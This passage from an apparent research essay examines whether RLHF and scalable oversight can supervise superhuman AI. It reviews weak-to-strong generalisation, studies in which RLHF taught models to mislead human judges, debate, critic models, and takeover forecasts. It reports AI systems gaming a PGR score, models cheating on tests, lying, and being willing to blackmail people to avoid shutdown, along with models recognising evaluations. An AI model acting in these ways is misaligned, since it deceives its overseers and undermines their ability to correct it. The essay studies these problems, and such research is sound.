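The student is a large model that has already learned a great deal from predicting text, so the supervisor may only need to show it which task people want done, not how to do it. The student may therefore not copy the supervisor's mistakes, even though the training rewards it for doing so.

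The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score).

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the strong ceiling is 80%, and the student gets 70%. The student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero, and one that reached the ceiling would have 100%. The measure doesn't show how large the gap was. A student that gains one point out of a possible two also has a PGR of 50%.

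### Language tasks, chess and reward models

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on chess puzzles, and on the human comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
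|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding students for confidence in their own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where the gap was small | Going through two models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the conversations, without the ratings |

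Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, which is encouraging because the training data didn't indicate which labels were wrong. But they did worst at reward modelling, the part of the experiment closest to RLHF. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 10% means that the student reaches only 62%. The researchers couldn't explain why students did so much worse at reward modelling than on language questions.

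They also left training a policy against the reward model for future work, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the argument against RLHF that concerns optimisation.

Leike had also wondered whether people could supervise easy tasks and rely on a model to extend what it learned to hard ones. The researchers tested this on chess puzzles, using correct answers so that wrong labels couldn't explain a failure. Models trained only on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did no better than before the training, and sometimes slightly worse. The approach worked better on language questions, where large models trained on easy examples often did well.

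### Letting the student disagree

The largest improvement came from a simple change to the training on language questions. Normally, the student learns to match the supervisor's label, which is a probability that the answer is "yes". The researchers replaced that target with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer.

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and α sets how much weight it gets. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80% but the student answers "no". Ordinary training would push the student towards 80%. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 80%, or 20%, so training strengthens the student's "no". The researchers raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training so that the student could learn the task from its supervisor before its own answers got more weight.

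This confidence term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. For example, if the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, the student's score would rise from 65% to almost 76%. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

The term does not depend on whether the supervisor or the student is right, however. It helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree, but it would make a confidently wrong student more confident. It slightly reduced performance when the supervisor and the student were close in ability. The researchers also set the threshold between "yes" and "no" so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which was possible because they had balanced the questions that way. They considered this practical only for tasks with few possible answers, which excludes most of what people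 ask a chatbot to do.

None of the team's methods worked on all three kinds of task. One method, going through intermediate models, was a small-scale version of the team's plan to have each AI system help align the next. It helped considerably with chess, where going straight from a weak model to a much stronger one had worked badly, but only a little in early tests on language questions and not at all with reward models.

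### What the researchers inferred about RLHF

Burns and colleagues concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". By "naive" they meant training directly on the labels without correcting for errors in them. In an appendix about the team's plan, they wrote that the first model able to automate alignment research will probably be superhuman in some important ways, "so RLHF is unlikely to be sufficient". Both statements are more cautious than the announcement five months earlier that such techniques "will not scale", although Leike and Sutskever co-wrote both the paper and the announcement.

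The experiments justify the more cautious wording. Models trained on flawed labels did not reproduce all the flaws, and the researchers called their results "highly encouraging". But on the task that matters most for RLHF, about 90% of the gap usually remained. If the same happened with human supervisors, the model would rate answers much less accurately than it was capable of doing.

The experiments also provide little evidence about deception. The student models failed by not using all their capabilities, and nobody tested whether a model would deliberately hide its mistakes from a supervisor. In their plan, the researchers listed the assumption that models trained only to predict text would not have long-term goals of their own or deceive people in pursuit of them. They did not think this was necessarily true and wanted someone to check it.

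### How a weak model differs from a person

The researchers described two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the real problem. One is that the students weren't very good at imitating their supervisors. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which seems encouraging for supervising superhuman systems. But models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A superhuman model might therefore copy a human evaluator's mistakes much more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

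To test how much this matters, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, so that the student only had to repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to almost zero. With the confidence term, it fell from around 80% to about 5%. This is an extreme case, because a human evaluator's opinion won't be written at the end of the question, but it shows that the good results depended on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

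In a related test, the researchers compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the student could easily predict the mistakes, it hardly improved on its supervisor. The 2017 method allowed for evaluators who sometimes answered at random, and random mistakes are the kind a student can most easily overcome.

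The other difference is what the student has already seen. GPT-4's training text probably included people answering questions much like those in the tests, so the supervisor only had to bring out something familiar. People can't write examples of superhuman work, so a future model might acquire superhuman knowledge in other ways, such as trial and error, and that knowledge might be harder to bring out.

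To address this, the researchers ran one small experiment in which AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, supervised newer networks that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer networks recovered about half of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy they reached when trained on correct labels. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that no one expressed in a model's pretraining data, at least for recognising objects in photographs.

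### The end of the team

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024, Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned a few days later. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted Leike's complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

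Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them said OpenAI had never made clear how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to control future ones.

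The dispute was about priorities and resources, not about whether people can supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Neither the team's disbanding nor Leike's criticism of OpenAI's priorities settles whether RLHF will scale. According to one source, a shortage of computing power held up the team's more ambitious ideas, which left its premise less well tested.

### Weak-to-strong research after the team

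Training a student on more labels from a weak supervisor can reduce its advantage over that supervisor. Burns and colleagues pointed out that with unlimited labels, a student should eventually learn to predict its supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would fall to zero. In their experiments, large students often improved at first, then got worse before they had seen every example once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long, based on a theoretical analysis. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments with language models in which adding more labelled examples eventually wiped out the student's advantage, even when it was much more capable than its teacher. A company that tried to fix a weak evaluator by collecting more of the same ratings could therefore lose some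 of that advantage.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests on hundreds of language models saved at different stages of learning to predict text. Models saved early in this training could not outperform a weak supervisor, and the ability appeared fairly suddenly as training progressed. This supports the idea that weak supervision mainly brings out what a model has already learned, which makes it more important to know whether future models will learn superhuman skills in a form that people's ratings can bring out.

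Some newer methods get much better results but would be hard to use with human supervisors. In *Trust Functions* (2026), a second network predicts which of the weak supervisor's labels are correct, and the student learns only from those. This method recovers nearly all of the lost performance. But the network makes its predictions from the weak model's internal activations, and researchers have no comparable access to a human evaluator's thoughts.

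Leike returned to the problem at Anthropic, this time with AI doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend a week tuning existing methods on a set of chat comparisons, using small models as supervisor and student. Their best PGR was 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, sharing their findings, and reached 97% at a cost of about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies' best method also achieved a PGR of 94% on mathematics and 47% on code.

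The AI researchers could submit as many attempts as they liked and receive a PGR score for each, which the experimenters calculated from the correct answers. Supervisors of a superhuman system couldn't get that score on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers, so they would have to develop a method on tasks they can check and hope that it works on the others. The early evidence on this is mixed. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's normal training system, they found no significant improvement. They suspected that they hadn't found a good way to bring out the larger model's own judgments.

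The AI researchers also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the strong model choose that answer every time. On the coding questions, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, another ran the program. The experimenters noticed and disqualified these entries.

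## Experiments with judges who cannot tell good answers from bad

Burns and colleagues measured how much a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor's labels. They did not test the situation that the argument against RLHF is about, in which a strong model is trained to win a weak judge's approval. If the argument is right, this training will make outputs more convincing but not more correct wherever judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can test this on tasks with known answers by using judges who have less time, information or skill than they would need to find those answers themselves.

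### Approval without accuracy

The best-known experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used two tasks. In one, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer. In the other, a model writes a Python program to solve a problem, and the program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests, an average of 34.

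They started with small open models of about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question and the other on judgments from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three easy tests.

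Human judges then evaluated the outputs. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and were not told whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

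| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in how often people approved outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| How often people judged wrongly | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| How often people approved wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing between two answers. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it failed. With the task-specific reward model, people judged wrongly more than half the time after RLHF.

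The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds) than on earlier ones (540 seconds). The outputs had become harder to judge. Before RLHF, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics more plausible. The programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the students checking them relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one.

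Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, using the same algorithm and changing only the source of the reward. Accuracy improved, and the wrong answers that remained misled people much less often.

Probing, which looks for signs of bad behaviour in a network's internal activations, didn't help either. A probe had detected almost perfectly when another model was writing deliberately flawed code, as researchers had trained it to do. On the programs from this experiment, the same kind of probe did little better than chance.

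The time limits make the result less decisive. Most of these readers could have found the right answer in the passage if they had been given an afternoon, so the experiment is partly about cases where good judgment takes too long, as with the office-cleaning robot of 2016. But contractors who rate a chatbot's answers also work quickly.

### A problem with the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as an attempt to build on this work. When Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

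This probably happened because the code cut off each story after fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in 86 to 88% of cases they didn't. So the policy usually lacked the information to identify the right answer. The reward model couldn't check the answer either, because it received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. Training could therefore improve little except how good the argument sounded.

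They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. This reversed the original result, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72% during training as the reward rose.

In one further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. Training neither helped nor harmed, as with evaluators who split evenly between right and wrong answers. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned almost nothing useful, but something else in the original setup must have contributed to the earlier decline in accuracy. The researchers didn't have the computing power to find out what.

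The first author of the original study replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either. But those judges had other help, and the paper doesn't mention that the stories were cut.

The critique has gaps too, since Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human judges. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read, but they didn't train a corrected version. They agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and write that this has happened in commercial systems trained on their users' ratings. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF, which uses paid annotators.

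I would put more weight on the human measurements than on the training result.

The evaluators approved more wrong answers when the arguments became more polished, regardless of what went wrong in the training. But the originators of RLHF were worried about systems that know more than their evaluators. In this study the evaluators had the passage, while the model had usually trained without the part of it needed to answer. The study is good evidence that polished arguments fool people who are short of time, but much weaker evidence about what RLHF does to a model that knows the answer.

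### Giving the judge an assistant

The proposals of 2018 all assumed that AI could make people better judges. Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea in 2022, with a design called sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had suggested. The participants know less about the task than the model, and experts know more than both. The participants try to reach the right answer with only the model's help, and researchers then compare their answers with the experts'.

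The tasks were exam questions from many subjects and questions about passages that the participants didn't have time to read properly. Participants could ask a chatbot anything they liked, knowing that it was often wrong. With its help they did substantially better than either they or the chatbot did alone, though not as well as experts. So people could use an unreliable assistant without simply copying it. But nobody had trained this chatbot to win these people's approval on these questions, so the experiment leaves out the optimisation that the argument against RLHF depends on.

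#### AI critics

An assistant can also look for mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike and Ouyang, trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading, which is a harder and more relevant test. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but even they seemed to recognise some flaws that they didn't mention. This is a small version of the problem in ARC's vault example, where the system has information that its overseers need and doesn't pass it on.

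McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), again with Leike, applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time, and the AI caught more bugs than the contractors paid to review the code.

The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT's RLHF training data that human evaluators had rated flawless. Most of those tasks had nothing to do with code. Evaluators were therefore already missing errors in ordinary work for a commercial product, well before any system was generally superhuman.

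The critic models sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This works only if the person can tell whether a bug is real once the critic has pointed to it. The critic was also trained with RLHF, so if people can't judge its criticisms, training may produce a critic that is good at sounding perceptive.

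Wen and colleagues noted that most research on AI assistance, with the exception of work by Saunders and colleagues, hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Replacing the human judge with an AI has a similar weakness. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a commentator's informal impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will reward, which might not be what the user wanted.

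#### Debates with real judges

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes discouraging early experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could make an argument so long and complicated that neither side could say where it went wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 equally plausible steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but if she has to choose one step to attack, she has a 1% chance of choosing the false one. She lacks the knowledge that the honest debater had in the example about counting primes, where he knew the true numbers and so could always find the faulty half.

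Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard reading comprehension questions.

Later experiments with longer exchanges went better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people debate about stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and a weaker language model acting as judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as Irving and colleagues had hoped in 2018.

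In both of these studies, the judge's main disadvantage was not having read the story. A debater could quote the decisive sentence, and the judge would understand it. A superhuman system might have a different advantage, such as following reasoning that the judge can't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped weak models judge strong ones when they lacked a text that the strong ones had. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where both sides had the same information, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did as well by answering alone. Debate still beat a single adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer.

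The experiments support debate most clearly where the judge lacks a fact, as the evaluators of the robot hand did when they couldn't see depth. There is much less evidence that debate helps a judge who has all the facts but can't reason well enough to use them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) continues theoretical work on the problem of long arguments. In its protocol, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second debater no longer has to locate a single false step. The proof that honesty can win assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and it doesn't establish how real models or human judges would behave.

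#### How fast oversight weakens

Leike's graph showed AI pulling ahead of people, but not how quickly supervision would fail as the gap grew. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a contest in which a stronger model tries to get something past a weaker one, which has to catch it, and gave models Elo ratings for each role.

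They used four games. One was a debate, one was the party game Mafia, one involved finding a backdoor hidden in code, and the last was a simulated war game. They also calculated what would happen if models of increasing ability supervised each other in a chain, much as the Superalignment team had planned. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chance of successful oversight was:

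| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Three of the four figures are not far above that, although general ability and skill at a particular game are measured on different scales. The chances fell further for stronger systems.

These estimates come from games between language models, so we can't use them to predict when people will lose the ability to supervise a particular system. They do show how much the overseer's chance of success depends on the task. With the same gap, the overseer had an even chance in a debate but only one chance in ten of finding a backdoor.

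### Judging ideas for research

OpenAI's plan to hand alignment research to AI requires someone to recognise good research, ideally before anyone spends months on it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can recognise good proposals for AI safety experiments, the sort of work Leike would call a hard fuzzy task.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in answer to questions based partly on real projects. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

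The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that scores from other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is more informative, but that estimate is uncertain too. A stricter method, which could be used for only 50 of the pairs, put the human figure at 83%.

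The human results are as relevant to RLHF as the models' results. Before the discussions, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%. After discussion, it rose to 68% for the judgments they were most confident about, and it reached 77% once Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs with a large difference in score. So experienced people agreed fairly well on the clearest cases and much less on the rest. Some disagreements had a simple cause, such as one person misreading a proposal, which discussion resolved. Others were about whether a technique would work, which an hour of discussion can't settle.

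A LessWrong commenter objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance. By the commenter's calculation, researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little before deciding and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both scores. The models did somewhat better when the two proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 such pairs. This may be because, when the question is the same, the models pay too much attention to how directly each proposal answers it.

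Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, so there is little sign here that models automatically get better at judging research ideas as they improve at other things. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

The test also has a basic limitation. Nobody carried out the experiments, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might occasionally be right. If AI became much better than people at choosing research, its score could fall.

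*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids that problem by scoring results. A model designs experiments on a fixed AI research problem, another AI system writes the code and reports what happened, and the model decides what to try next. On each of the eight problems, the standard to beat is the best attempt by a human expert. To reach the same score, the experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

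The two tests measure different skills. In Sherburn's test, someone has already chosen the problem, and the model learns after each experiment whether its idea worked. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar division in political science, where the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

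### When a program can be the judge

If RLHF were difficult only because AI is better than people, mathematics should have been one of the first places where supervision failed. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the famous Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

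His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited irrelevant work and relied on a construction unlike anything she would have expected. People rating proofs by how convincing they looked might well have preferred a wrong proof that was clear and familiar.

But the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person or an AI has to write out every step in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and what has already been proved. However persuasive the proof is, Lean rejects it if it has a single gap, even one that an expert might overlook on page 300.

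The largest example so far came a month later. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to read it all, but nobody has to, because a computer can check every line.

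People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because Lean confirms only that the proof establishes that statement. If someone defined a term wrongly, Lean could certify a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and experts can examine them without following the argument. This is close to what the originators wanted from scalable oversight, which was to reduce a problem too large for a person to a small one that a person can handle, and leave the rest to a machine.

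When Aaronson wrote, some of OpenAI's 372 results had no Lean version. Mathematicians had to check those in the usual way, by reading and understanding the arguments, which were written by a system that may be better at mathematics than they are.

#### Weaker automatic checks

Few other automatic checks are as complete as Lean. A program's tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a reward based on the two easiest tests left true accuracy almost unchanged while people approved more programs. Passing all the tests was a much better measure of correctness, but it doesn't prove a program works on every input.

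Answer keys can also contain errors. TheoPhysEval is a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each requiring a final answer that the set's creators already know. According to a summary quoted in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026), GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. The physicists could correct these errors by going back over their calculations, which took a world expert about a day or less. Training with the original key as the reward would have penalised the model for these correct answers.

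The kind of judge available already affects which safety research companies automate. Anthropic describes AI systems that try to fix specific failures in small models, and calls this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. On tasks that are hard to supervise, it says, people's flawed judgment could let an AI's errors pass. A benchmark is still a weaker judge than Lean, since an AI can raise its score without solving the problem, as two of the AI systems in the weak-to-strong project did.

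Many questions in AI safety don't even have a benchmark. Baig and colleagues mention forecasting the risks of future systems, and detecting deception, which depends on working out what a model believes and intends. Nobody knows how to write either as a theorem for Lean to check, so for now people have to judge the answers.

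## 2025 and 2026: what the originators say now

Leike, Christiano and Irving helped develop RLHF and the methods meant to extend it, and in 2026 all three spoke at length about where the problem stands. None thinks anyone has solved it. They disagree about how reassuring current models' good behaviour is, and about whether companies should slow down in the meantime.

### Leike: good results "on easy mode"

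Leike, now at Anthropic, is the most hopeful. In January 2026 he published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable".

Leike had been nervous a year earlier. AI companies were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, and some researchers feared that this would teach models to pursue their own goals and deceive people. Several of the first models trained this way behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a memo about this for his colleagues at Anthropic, which he says "didn't age well".

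Leike changed his mind largely because of automated auditing. One AI system receives a scenario, such as the tested model being a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make that model misbehave. Another AI system then scores the conversation. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well.

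Simple fixes turned out to be very effective. To stop blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic's researchers made some example answers, some scenarios for reinforcement learning and some synthetic data for reward modelling. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate was essentially zero. (Leike noted that it would be just as easy to push a model the other way and make an evil version of Claude.)

A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. With Opus 4.5, the researchers found that one set of training data made the model much more likely to recognise tests, so they removed that data. The final model recognised fewer tests and behaved better, so Leike thinks recognising tests explains only a small part of the improvement. He couldn't say whether that was true of other companies' models.

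But he also wrote that all this was alignment "on easy mode", because the models "aren't really superhuman yet". People can still read what the models produce, and the methods above depend on researchers to read transcripts, make training examples and check whether the auditor's scores are sensible. Once models do things that people don't understand, Leike expects the work to feel like improving results on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Researchers could keep raising the score without knowing whether it still measured good behaviour. He called this the hard problem of alignment and said it remained unsolved.

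Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who is not one of RLHF's originators, had described the same divide two months earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want. Yet he remained very worried about future models. He wrote that overseeing a system less intelligent than people shouldn't be very hard, because a person can read a transcript and see whether something is wrong. With a more intelligent system, he wrote, "you have no way of obtaining ground truth".

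### An automated researcher first

Anthropic's scalable oversight team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks, Leike's term for difficult tasks with no clear way to check success. They didn't make much progress, and Leike wrote that they didn't really know why. His best guess is that they were practising on the wrong tasks. To test whether AI help improves judgment, researchers need fuzzy tasks with reliable answers, and reasoning doesn't seem to help on the ones they have. Methods such as critique and debate work by adding reasoning, so they couldn't help much on those tasks. If this guess is right, the poor results are weak evidence about harder tasks where reasoning does help, but researchers also lack a good way to test their methods before they need them.

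This seems to be a problem for the plan to hand alignment research to AI, since judging research ideas is itself a hard fuzzy task. Leike answers in *Alignment is not solved* with the idea behind OpenAI's 2022 plan, that people only have to align a system as good as they are at alignment research, not a superintelligence. They could read and understand its work, because alignment research is "our domain of expertise after all". And if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a system with the same ability should be able to as well.

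By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Leike also argued that much alignment research isn't fuzzy. Researchers can measure weak-to-strong generalisation by the performance gap recovered, and the alignment of a finished model by automated auditing. Where the research needs taste, he suggested giving models examples of good taste to learn from, or having them try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and repeat those experiments several times. Decisions requiring taste took up only a small part of his team's time.

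Somebody still has to recognise the interesting findings, and in the *TASTE* study experienced researchers barely agreed about proposals before discussing them. Scores can also mislead, as when AI researchers at Anthropic raised their performance gap recovered (PGR) without using the weak supervisor.

A reader raises a different objection in a comment on the post. Human scientists correct their mistakes partly because independent groups make different ones and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related models, does most of the research, its copies may all make the same mistakes. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a safety method, five independent reviewers will all miss it about once in 3,000 cases, while five copies of a model that always err together will all miss it once in five. Repeating an experiment many times, as Leike suggests, will catch flukes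 but not a misjudgment that every copy shares.

The reader adds that all research requires fuzzy judgment, even in deciding how to organise a program or which results to plot, so people can't check just the fuzzy parts. The errors may also become more common. Today's models can learn good judgment from a great deal of human writing, but beyond human ability they would have to learn more of it from people's preferences, which would be least reliable there.

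People could supply the missing independence while the automated researcher remains at about their own level, but it may exceed them in some areas from the start. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Leike and his co-authors expected the first model able to automate alignment research to already be superhuman in some important ways. A system that matches its overseers at designing experiments but far exceeds them at mathematics could justify a safety method with a proof they can't follow. By October 2026, AI was producing proofs that almost nobody had understood. Checking such a proof in Lean would help only if the safety question could be stated as a theorem.

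Leike's own reservation was that capabilities might improve so quickly that people would have little time left to align superintelligence. He wrote that AI had begun to automate AI research.

### Christiano: the danger may be months away

Christiano's main concern is now speed. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and he serves on its Safety and Security Committee. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

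He expected that AI could soon do all of AI research, though he was very unsure whether this would take several months or several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence. Without more robust alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, in which case most people could die. He said he "resonated with" "An Alien Mind", a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on whether rapid self-improvement is consistent with safe development.

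Two months later he gave three public lectures in Toronto, on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He then gave more precise estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
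|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Loss of control within one year | 4% | All things considered |
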